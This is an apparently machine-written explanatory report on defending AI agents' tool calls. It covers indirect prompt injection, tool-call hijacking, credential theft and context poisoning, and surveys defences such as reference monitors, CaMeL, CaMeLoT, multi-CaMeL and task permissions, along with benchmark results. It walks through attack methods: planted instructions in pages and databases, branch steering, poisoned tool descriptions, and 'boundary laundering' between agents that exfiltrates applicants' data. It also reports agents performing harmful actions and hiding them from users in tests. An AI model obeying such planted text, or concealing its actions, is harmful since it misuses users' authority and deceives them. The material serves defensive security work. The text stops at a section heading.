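# Matching Threats to Controls When an AI Agent Calls a Tool

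## How an agent calls a tool, and the four threats to that call

An AI agent is a language model connected to ordinary software that can act on the world, such as an email account, a database, a web browser, or a command shell. The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as the recipient of a message or the path of a file. The surrounding software then executes the request. An attacker who can influence those calls can use whatever access the agent has.

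A tool call faces four threats. In tool-call hijacking, an attacker causes a call the user did not ask for, or changes the arguments of a call the user did ask for. In delegated prompt injection, which most of the literature calls indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in data that the agent retrieves, and the agent carries them out with the user's authority. In credential exfiltration, a password, key or token held by or for the agent reaches someone not entitled to it. In context poisoning, the text the model works from comes to include content that should not be there.

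The number of tools open to such misuse has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that take actions.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a user tells an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a manager. The agent has three tools, which fetch pages, read files and send mail. The manager's address is in a contacts file.

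An agent works in a loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks into six steps. The loop starts with the context, which is all the text the model reads when it chooses its next step. At first the context holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool. Two optional steps can follow, in which the agent adds documents from a store and the model writes out its reasoning. The model then writes a call that names the page-fetching tool and gives the page's address as the argument. The call is only text until software outside the model reads it, applies whatever checks the developer installed, and runs the tool. The text of the page is then added to the context.

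The loop then repeats, and the model's input now includes a stranger's writing as well as the user's request. The model calls the file reader on the second pass to find the manager's address. It calls the mail tool on the third pass with a recipient, a subject and a body.

Developers can write the tool descriptions themselves, but many agents now get them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling tools on separate servers. Anthropic proposed MCP in 2024, and the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) lists it among the usual ways of calling tools, along with direct integration and OpenAI's function calling. An MCP server publishes each tool's name, description and parameters. The agent's software copies these into the model's context and sends the model's calls to the server, which runs them. One agent can therefore use tools from many suppliers,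 but it also reads text from all of them before it does anything for the user.

Software can intervene at three points in the loop. Before the call runs, it can compare the tool's name and arguments with a policy. When the request goes out, it can add a secret that the model never held or limit where the request may go. When the result comes back, it can mark the text as untrusted or remove sensitive fields before the model reads the result. This software is an enforcement point if it runs outside the model, every tool call must pass through it, and it can allow, change or block the call.

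Where the code physically runs matters as much as when. Surapani and colleagues compare six placements.

| Where the check runs | What information reaches it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Tool name and arguments | Other code may call the tool by a path that skips the check |
| In the software that runs the agent | The task, earlier steps, any sub-agents | Tied to one framework |
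| In a wrapper around each tool | Tool name and arguments | Side effects hidden inside the tool |
| At the tool server, or a gateway in front of it | The resource, the operation, the access token | Often neither the task nor the untrusted text behind the call |
| In a sandbox around the process | Files, network connections, processes | The purpose of the action |
| In the service that owns the resource | The operation and the account making it | Usually who asked for it, and why |

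In the table, checks closer to the resource have less information about the task but more power to stop an action. In the email example, code that runs with the agent can compare the recipient with the words "my manager". The mail server cannot, because it receives only a valid message from a valid account, but no message leaves without passing through it. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) similarly finds, from the systems it reviews, that a check's placement determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can prevent. One of those systems intercepts a browser's web requests, and another confines the process of an MCP server. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a deployment needs several checks in layers.

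### The four threats in the example

Suppose the web page contains an article and also instructions that an attacker wrote for agents. If the model follows those instructions, that is delegated prompt injection. The attacker can do this without an account on the system, because the agent acts with the user's account.

Tool-call hijacking refers to the wrong call itself. For example, the agent opens a payroll file that it didn't need for the summary, or sends the right email to a stranger. Planted instructions often cause such calls, so one incident often falls under both threats. A false address in a document the agent consults can have the same effect without giving any instruction.

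Credential exfiltration can happen, for example, when the mail tool's login token is stored in a file the agent can read. The token can then end up in the body of the email or in a request to an outside website.

Context poisoning takes two forms, which need different remedies. The first involves sensitive data. For example, the agent reads a file that contains salaries, and the figures end up in the summary. This can happen without an attacker. The second involves planted content, as when the agent saves a passage from the page in its long-term memory and the passage affects a different task the next week.

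Within hijacking, Wang and colleagues separate action switching, in which the attack makes the agent call a different tool from the one the user specified, from parameter manipulation, in which the tool is correct but the model copies a false value into the call. In their examples, a switch turns a balance check into a cash transfer, and the manipulated parameters are an account number and a filename. Which control can help depends on the type of attack. A list of permitted tools may stop the unwanted transfer, but it won't stop an email to the wrong recipient if the email tool is permitted. Wang and colleagues also describe attacks that falsify the facts on which an agent bases a decision. For example, a forged report can send the agent down the wrong branch of an "if" in the user's request. The resulting call may break no rule about tools or arguments.

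Different papers use different names for these threats. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a taxonomy of threats, puts delegated prompt injection under "instruction/intent hijacking" and stolen tokens under "credential/authority abuse". It gives tampering with tools its own heading, whereas *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) defines tool poisoning, which means planting instructions in a tool's description, as a form of indirect prompt injection. Wang and colleagues use "delegation exploitation" for a narrower threat than delegated prompt injection, covering only cases where the user told the agent to follow the instructions in a document.

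"Context poisoning" is the least settled term. The taxonomy splits it into "memory/knowledge poisoning" and "contextual data leakage". Wang and colleagues describe the context as poisoned when a false tool result distorts the model's reasoning within a single task, with no stored memory involved. A product or paper that offers protection against context poisoning may therefore address any one of these problems but not the others.

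### Why the check has to be outside the model

The easiest control to add would be a sentence in the developer's instructions forbidding email to anyone except the manager. Such sentences have some effect. Surapani and colleagues accept that training models to rank the developer's and user's instructions above retrieved text also leads them to propose fewer unauthorized actions. They recommend such training as a first filter but object to making it the only one.

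Part of the difficulty is that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, contrast this with processors and databases. A processor checks a separately stored permission to determine whether it may run the contents of a region of memory as a program. A well-built database query sends the command separately from the user's values. A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, the small units into which software cuts text. The markers that label some of them as the developer's instructions are also tokens, so a web page can contain imitations of those markers.

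Bhattarai and Vu state this as a theorem. If trusted and untrusted text share one stream, and the system decides which parts are commands from their content alone, then some text has a nonzero probability of making the model treat data as a command. They sketch a proof, but the theorem gives no rate, so the probability could be one in a billion. They say the theorem does not predict that every deployment will be compromised. It does mean that no such system can be guaranteed never to treat data as a command, which matters when an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

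Measured rates are not very steady either. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), a set of tests on agents with memory and tools, reports that matched results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 went from 1 in 126 to 16 in 74 between two served versions of the model, distinguished by their fingerprints. Testing the first version would have given an operator little warning of the second version's rate. The paper recommends requiring external authorization for consequential actions, whatever rate a test has found.

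The other difficulty would remain even if a model could separate commands from data perfectly, because permission depends on the deployment. Whether an agent may send a certain file to a certain address depends on who the user is, what they asked for, what the employer's policy allows, and whether someone withdrew an approval an hour ago. A model cannot learn those facts from a sentence that asks for the file, however carefully it reads. The check therefore has to take them from a source that the model's output cannot alter. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes such a monitor. It relies on each tool's registered details and the purpose of the active task, and ignores any claim of authority in the call's arguments.

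Bhattarai and Vu divide the work into three steps: propose, decide, execute. The model proposes an action from a fixed list. A program containing no language model then evaluates a function,

σ(action, arguments, circumstances) → allow or deny,

where the circumstances include the user's identity, the scope of the session and the labels on the data. Only after an "allow" does trusted code turn the proposal into a real call. Persuasive text on a web page can change what the model proposes, but it is not an input to σ. The resulting guarantee is limited to forbidden calls. A user who may send email can still send a harmful one, and so can an agent that acts for that user.

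The damage an agent can do depends on its abilities, and a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of them. Jarmak (2026) makes this point in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* about an incident in which an agent could reach both a database and its backups.

### Three ideas from older computer security

The program that evaluates σ is called a reference monitor, a name that dates from Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. Anderson wrote the study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though any of them might be hostile and all of them could run their own programs on it. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. It must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to test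 completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial operating system of the day and found that it suspended its memory check whenever the supervisor program worked on a user's behalf. It also had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. In an agent, the model takes the place of the user's program, and the monitor stands between the model and the tools. A model cannot meet these requirements as its own monitor, if only because nobody can test a model completely.

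Even a perfect monitor cannot enforce a rule that its policy omits. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions with a checking core backed by mathematical proofs, makes this limit explicit. It aims to block forbidden calls even when the agent deliberately proposes them, provided that the agent cannot edit the policy or issue its own approvals and that nobody interferes with the path from the check to the tool. If a compromised directory supplies the wrong address, the monitor applies its policy correctly and the email still goes to the wrong address. Every control leaves some residual risk, which is what an attacker can still achieve when the control works as designed.

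*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) drew design principles from the experience of that period, including complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Several common arrangements for agents do not meet this requirement. Surapani and colleagues mention approving a whole account before work begins, when nobody yet knows which calls will follow, and keeping logs that record a harmful action only after it has happened.

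Another of the principles is least privilege, which means giving every program and user only the permissions the job requires. For an agent, this can apply to the arguments it passes to a tool as well as to the list of tools. The summarising agent needs all three of its tools, but its file reader needs only the contacts file, and its mail tool needs only one recipient. Restricting the arguments would still allow the user's task but block most of what an attacker might want. However, somebody has to derive those restrictions from a request in ordinary language, and people use agents largely because they do not want to spell out each step in advance.

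The third idea explains why valid credentials are no protection. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain what went wrong. The compiler had permission to update the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not access. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system had checked the compiler's permissions and correctly found that it was allowed to write there.

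A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. The compiler had one authority from the user and another from the system, and nothing tied each action to the right one. Hardy's subtitle points to capabilities as the remedy. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter may use the object it names. If the compiler had required such a ticket along with the file name, the user could not have supplied one for the billing file. Researchers who work on agents use "capability" more broadly, for a permission that is attached to a particular value or task and states what may be done with it.

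Agents have the same problem in a harder form. Surapani and colleagues trace a case in which a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent delegates the job to a second agent without passing on the read-only limit on its permission. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it cannot tell that the request came from a stranger's email rather than the user. The instruction arrives inside a document, whereas Hardy's compiler received its bad instruction from an identifiable user through an explicit command. The agent also behaves differently from one run to the next.

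### How researchers measure attacks and usefulness

Most of the figures published for controls at the tool call depend on two quantities. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Neither means much alone, since an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no ordinary tasks. In the tests in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Anthropic's models had attack success rates of zero, but there was no matching measure of benign utility, so it was unclear whether the models had resisted the attack or were simply reluctant to call tools.

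The usual test bed is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated applications with working tools. Each user task is a request in plain language, and each injection task is a goal for the attacker, such as obtaining a security code. The benchmark places the attacker's text where outsiders could plausibly put it, such as in an incoming email, and pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment.

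| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Fixed code decides each outcome, mainly by comparing the state of the environment before and after the run to see, for example, whether an appointment appeared or money left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injected instruction that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. They also report utility under attack, the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effect. A defence that stops the attacker by abandoning the user's task scores poorly on this measure.

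One percentage point of attack success on the original set is about six of the 629 cases. These cases reuse 27 attacker goals, so they are much less independent than the total suggests. The result also depends on which attack the tester chose. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes run several attacks on each case and count a success if any of them works, which better approximates an attacker who adapts.

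AgentDojo is still in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers. But AgentDojo's contents have changed, so percentages from different years may rest on different cases. A US government version, *agentdojo inspect*, added attacker goals involving mass data theft, which the original now includes, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairings.

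Wang and colleagues object, more seriously, that in AgentDojo and the four other benchmarks they examined, the user's request determines nearly everything the agent has to do. A defence that prevents retrieved text from influencing the agent's actions therefore loses few points on these benchmarks. It could fail many more tasks in an office where people routinely tell an agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it.

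## Instructions hidden in retrieved data: separating planning from reading

In delegated prompt injection, an attacker only needs to plant text where an agent will later read it, such as a web page, an incoming email, a shared document or a comment in a code repository. If that text determines the agent's next tool call, the call still runs with the user's permissions, because the software attaches those permissions to the session, not to the text that led to the call.

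Models follow such text partly because developers train them to follow instructions, and partly because of how they process input. A language model computes each new word by giving some parts of its context more weight, called attention, than others. Wang and colleagues attribute prompt injection to planted text drawing attention away from the developer's instructions. The agent can't ignore the page, because the user asked for a summary of it.

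### How often models still obey planted instructions

The best-known early measurements date from January 2025, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. Newly written attacks raised the attack success rate from 11% to 81%. Anthropic has replaced that model several times since, but the size of the jump is still instructive because it came from changing the attacks, not the model.

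Gray Swan AI, a security company, later ran a much larger public test, a three-week competition with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model was successfully attacked, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

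In most of the scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. For a control at the tool call, the action matters whether or not the reply hides it, and harmful actions were more common than the headline success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried them out in about 16% of attempts, and more robust models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in 1% to 3%. The organisers also chose actions close to the agent's assigned work. For example, an agent sorting email might mark an urgent message as read, which a list of permitted tools would not prevent.

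Participants could see the conversation and the exact call they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the denominator includes every exploratory attempt, which lowers the rates. Participants submitted only 67,634 attempts for judging, and about 13% of those succeeded.

Against every model, successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts and did not level off. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Across models, the correlation between general ability and attack success was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.31). The developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

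More recent figures come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attacks, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the same 3.77% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% for the other two GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI generates these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models, so an attacker using different methods might succeed more than 0.21% of the time.

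Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

The success rate of injection attacks on the same model can vary widely between settings. According to figures VentureBeat took from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 200 attempts would almost always include a success. The 78.6% rate suggests that attacks succeeded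 quickly in some test cases and kept failing in others, so a persistent attacker's success rate cannot be calculated from the single-attempt rate alone.

### Marking, detecting and training

The defences that require the fewest resources act on the model or on the text it reads. They make up 25 of the 41 that Wang and colleagues surveyed. Some mark untrusted text, for instance by placing it between delimiters or transforming it to look different from instructions. Others use a small classifier or another language model to detect planted instructions, then remove them or stop the task. A third group fine-tunes the model on examples to follow the user's instructions over planted ones.

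Detection, marking and training make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out. A detector removes only the planted text it recognises. Marking and training leave that text in the context and reduce the chance that it determines the next call, by an amount that depends on the wording, the model and the task. A low failure rate on known attacks doesn't put a limit on the failure rate for new ones, particularly when the attacker adapts to the defence.

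*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) illustrates both points. On existing benchmark cases, no attack succeeded against any configuration tested, even without a defence, because the underlying model was recent. On newly generated cases, the attack success rate without a defence was 17.5%. Two detectors, PromptArmor and one based on the small language model DeBERTa, each cut this to 7.5%, but the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and only 40% with DeBERTa. SecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist injection, also had a rate of 17.5%. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so differences of a few points mean little.

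PromptArmor removed more than half of the successful attacks and left most tasks intact, which is a good reason to use a detector. But none of these methods can rule out a particular call. Dziemian and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the competition and recommend designs that keep untrusted text from influencing which actions the agent chooses.

### CaMeL: a fixed plan and a reader without tools

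In 2023, the software developer Willison proposed the "dual LLM pattern", in which one language model plans and a separate one reads untrusted text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) built on this pattern and introduced CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts in detail.

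The planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the contents of a retrieved page or file. From these it writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python, which excludes constructs such as open-ended loops. For the request to summarise a web page and email the summary to the user's manager, the program might read:

```
page     = fetch_page(page_address)
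summary  = ask_reader("Summarise this page", page, Text)
contacts = read_file("contacts")
address  = ask_reader("Find the manager's address", contacts, EmailAddress)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Summary", body=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the page and stores the text in the variable `page`. The planning model does not see that text. The model has already written the instructions for handling the text, much as someone can write a spreadsheet formula before filling in the cells.

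Summarising needs a language model, so on the second line the interpreter passes the page to the reading model. This model has no tools and can only return a value of the type the program specifies, which is free text for the summary and an email address for the manager. The interpreter stores the answer in another variable.

The interpreter also attaches two records to each value. "Sources" lists where the value came from, and "Readers" lists who may see it. These records are CaMeL's capabilities. A value computed from other values inherits their capabilities. In the example, the source of `summary` is the website, and anyone may read it because the page is public. The source of `address` is the user's contacts file.

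Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function written in advance. The function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy for the mail tool might require that the recipient's address come from the user or the contacts file, and that every recipient be allowed to read the message. The example passes both tests. Only the interpreter can run tools, so it is the enforcement point.

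Now suppose the page contains planted instructions to open the payroll file and email it to a stranger. The reading model may well follow them, but it can only write to `summary`. The program has no line that opens the payroll file, and it computes the recipient from the contacts file, which the page cannot change. The attacker can still make the summary false or insert a harmful link, and the manager will receive it from a colleague's account.

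The capabilities matter more when the plan needs a value from an untrusted source. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to the author named on the page, the recipient's address would come from the website, and the policy would have to allow or block its use. CaMeL protects the choice of calls by separating planning from reading, and it uses policies to deal with altered arguments. FIDES, a related system, also labels data to stop untrusted sources from triggering sensitive actions.

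### What the fixed plan costs

In the original tests in 2025, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Later evaluations have mostly found a larger gap, although they used other models, tasks and policies.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. Their results imply that CaMeL completed 49 of them, about half. In 22 tasks, the planning model wrote a program that didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might improve. In at least 17 others, the policies blocked a legitimate task. A better model won't necessarily help with these, because the policy itself rejects something the user asked for.

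*The Devil is in the Context* found that CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate of the defences it tested, 2.5%, which would be one success if there were 40 cases. But the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and DRIFT, another defence that separates planning from untrusted data, on five models. With either defence, the attack success rate was at most 6.4%, compared with 50.4% for one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without a defence. Task completion without an attack ranged from 26% to 67%. The security gain is consistent across tests, but the 77% figure looks like a favourable case.

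One drawback of CaMeL is that its planning model must write the program before anyone has seen the data. An ordinary agent can call a calendar tool, look at the result and work out that the third field is the start time. CaMeL's planning model has to write the code that extracts the start time in advance, so it needs a description of the result's format. AgentDojo's tool descriptions lack this information, so Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, added it to every tool, as the original CaMeL evaluation also had to do. They consider this a modest task that a developer does once for each set of tools. It is harder for an agent that discovers new tools through the Model Context Protocol while running, since somebody must supply and check the formats first.

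Documentation cannot help when an action becomes necessary only after the agent has seen a result. If a file refers to a second file, an ordinary agent opens the second file, but a CaMeL agent does so only if the planning model planned for that possibility. Requests to follow the instructions in a document are harder still, and Wang and colleagues place CaMeL among the 34 of 41 defences that cannot handle such tasks without a person's help.

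### What an attacker can still influence

Suppose a user says, "If the page reports a product recall, email the whole team; otherwise just email my manager." The program will contain both emails, so an attacker who controls the page can choose which one the agent sends. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. It doesn't violate CaMeL's guarantee, which they define as control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's calls stay within a plan determined only by the user's request and other trusted information. The guarantee limits the attacker to paths already in the plan, so its value depends on what those paths contain.

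Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) propose a stricter standard in *The LLMbda Calculus*. Under this standard, changing untrusted input must not change the probabilities of the agent's visible actions, except by preventing the agent from finishing. Branch steering fails this standard, and many useful agents would too, because people often want an agent to act on what it finds.

Garby and colleagues also identify faults in CaMeL's implementation, which Peters-Gill and colleagues examine. The interpreter can miss a condition's influence on a value. For example, a program might set a variable to "no" and change it to "yes" if a web page mentions a recall. If the page doesn't mention one, the variable stays "no" and may keep its trusted label, even though the page's content determined the outcome. A policy that relies on the label would then treat the value as safe. When CaMeL retries failed calls,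 the pattern of failures can also reveal information about private values.

The planning model also relies on the tool descriptions it is given. If an attacker has altered a description, the model reads the altered version before it writes the program, so separating the model from retrieved data does not help.

### CaMeLoT: checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each call when the program reaches it, so a program may fetch pages, pay for several uses of the reading model and change files before the interpreter blocks its last step. Each policy also applies to one call at a time, so it cannot naturally express a rule about the whole task, such as "every incident ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed".

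CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, a diagram of every point the program can reach and every step between them. An "if" becomes a fork, and a loop becomes a choice between repeating and exiting, so the diagram stays finite however many times the loop might run.

CaMeLoT then labels the diagram with the tool called at each point and the provenance of each argument. The labels have a fixed order of risk:

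trusted < user < untrusted < reading model's output

A value computed from several others takes the riskiest of their labels. The rules are formulas in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens along the paths of such a diagram. For example,

AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

means that on all paths (A) and at every point (G, for "globally"), a call to the messaging tool must have a trusted recipient. A program called a model checker searches the diagram for a violation. If it finds one, it returns the path that leads there. CaMeLoT turns the path into plain-language feedback, the planning model rewrites the program, and the check runs again until the plan passes or the allowed number of repairs runs out.

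The example program would fail under an equivalent rule for email because the reading model extracted the manager's address. CaMeLoT would reject the program before it fetched the page. The planning model could repair the program by getting the address from a lookup tool whose output the policy treats as trusted, if the developer has provided one.

Nikolaou and colleagues could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in this form. Most of the rest depend on facts available only at run time, such as who currently has access to a shared file. CaMeL and CaMeLoT agreed on 59 of 75 decisions to pass or block a plan. Most disagreements arose because CaMeL blocked a call because of such facts, so CaMeLoT leaves CaMeL's own checks in place.

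A second experiment tested rules about the order and completion of steps. A security team's agent was allowed to disconnect a computer from the network only after confirming which machine was affected and getting approval. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the comparison demonstrates a new kind of rule but doesn't measure how often such errors occur.

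CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request, and so reject a plan that breaks no security rule but omits the requested action. A language model fills in a fixed form, such as "tool B only after tool A", and ordinary code turns the form into a formula. The model identified exactly the right set of state-changing tools in 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. An error at this step would make the checker enforce the wrong task.

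The early check adds less protection against delegated prompt injection than these results might suggest. Under CaMeL, the planning model finishes the program before the agent retrieves anything, so retrieved text can't make the plan unsafe. CaMeLoT mainly catches the planning model's mistakes and user requests that break the rules. It also stops plans that would otherwise fail partway through. But it blocks some safe plans, because it treats any value of uncertain origin as tainted and ignores the conditions that decide whether a branch or loop runs.

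### When one agent instructs another

Many systems divide work among several agents. A coordinating agent receives the user's request and calls specialist agents as if they were tools, for example one for databases and one for messages. Each specialist treats the coordinator as its user. In tests, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such a system is not secure even if every agent in it runs CaMeL.

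Their demonstration had a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, all using GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained planted instructions. The coordinator's program retrieved the records, had its reading model summarise them, and inserted the summary into a sentence addressed to the notification agent. The coordinator's and database agent's plans did not change, but the notification agent's planning model received the whole sentence as its user's request and added an email that sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

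Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because data loses its untrusted status when it crosses from one agent to the next. They prove that it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data, provided that a user can ask an agent to call a tool and use the result in a later call. If the agent with the untrusted tool has an agent below it, some request will make it put the tool's result into the lower agent's instructions. If it has only an agent above it, the higher agent can call it once to get the result and again with instructions built from that result. Either way, untrusted data shapes a plan. Running CaMeL in each agent still blocks attacks that depend on changing one agent's plan from within, but it cannot secure the system as a whole.

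Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each communication into a `message` and `variables`. The `message` contains the instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads. The `variables` contain values that came from tools. The planning model does not see these values, and the receiving agent's program fetches them when it runs. In the email example, the coordinator would send the message "Email the supplied text to the supplied address" and pass the summary and the address as variables.

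The coordinator's planning model is instructed to follow this format, but security does not depend on whether it does. The interpreter refuses any call to another agent if the message depends on a tool's output. It also passes each variable with the records of its sources and permitted readers, so the receiving agent can apply the same policies to it.

To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents and ran 949 attack cases for each model and configuration.

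| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from running CaMeL in each agent. The few attacks that still succeeded all involved boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped them. Zero successful attacks in 949 cases is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, which Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute to the limits of the benchmark's attacks, not to immunity. They ran CaMeL without any policies on arguments, so the results measure only the separation of plans from data.

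The tests used AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-agent industrial maintenance tasks, without the 29 tasks that no agent could complete as written. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The restriction on messages lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the strongest two. A developer who has already accepted the drop from CaMeL therefore loses little more by protecting the boundaries between agents.

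Most of the failures occurred because the program could not add a step when a result made one necessary, as also happened with a single agent. Delegation also produced a subtler error. A specialist that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned data for a similar machine or period, and the coordinator's program, written before the answer arrived, used it without checking that it matched the request.

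The proof that multi-CaMeL preserves control-flow integrity covers agents in a strict hierarchy, where each specialist has a single superior, but not agents that exchange messages as equals or write to a shared memory. The proof also assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency correctly. Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL's interpreter, which can miss influence that passes through a condition, so a message that depends on untrusted data may still reach another agent's planning model labeled as trusted.

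## Calls to the wrong tool: task permissions and verified tool descriptions

CaMeL stops planted instructions from adding a call by fixing the agent's whole program in advance, but many ordinary tasks fail as a result. A less rigid approach lets the agent choose each step after seeing the previous result, but checks every call against a list of what the current task requires. A web page can still cause the model to request the payroll file, but the software blocks the call.

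Such a list deals with calls the user never requested when they are caused by text the agent reads while it works. The other cause is a tool description that is false from the start or that the supplier changes after the user has approved the tool. Tool descriptions need their own controls because they reach the model before the agent retrieves anything and can mislead whoever writes the list.

### Permissions for a single task

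An agent's credentials usually cover everything its user might ask for. An office agent may have permission to export all customer records because somebody needs them once a month. Task permissions leave that credential in place but block the export while the agent is writing a summary.

To create task permissions, trusted software first separates the user's request from any web page, attachment or tool result, and a language model or a person turns the request into rules about tools and arguments. The software freezes these rules before the agent reads any untrusted data. Ordinary code then checks each proposed call against the rules, which the model proposing the calls cannot change.

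For the task of summarising a web page and emailing the summary to the user's manager, the policy might be:

```
ALLOW fetch_page  if address = the address in the user's request     (once)
ALLOW read_file   if path = the contacts file                        (once)
ALLOW send_email  if recipient = the manager's address in contacts   (once)
BLOCK every other call
```

If the page contains instructions to open the payroll file and email it to a stranger, both calls fail because neither the path nor the recipient matches. A plain list of permitted tools would allow both, since the task needs the file reader and the mail tool. As with CaMeL, the attacker can still influence the summary's content.

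The rule for email is the hardest to write because the user said "my manager" instead of giving an address. If trusted software looks up the address before the agent opens the page, it can put that address in the rule. Otherwise, the rule has to name an acceptable source for the address, and the check has to track where the argument came from.

### Who writes the rules and what they check

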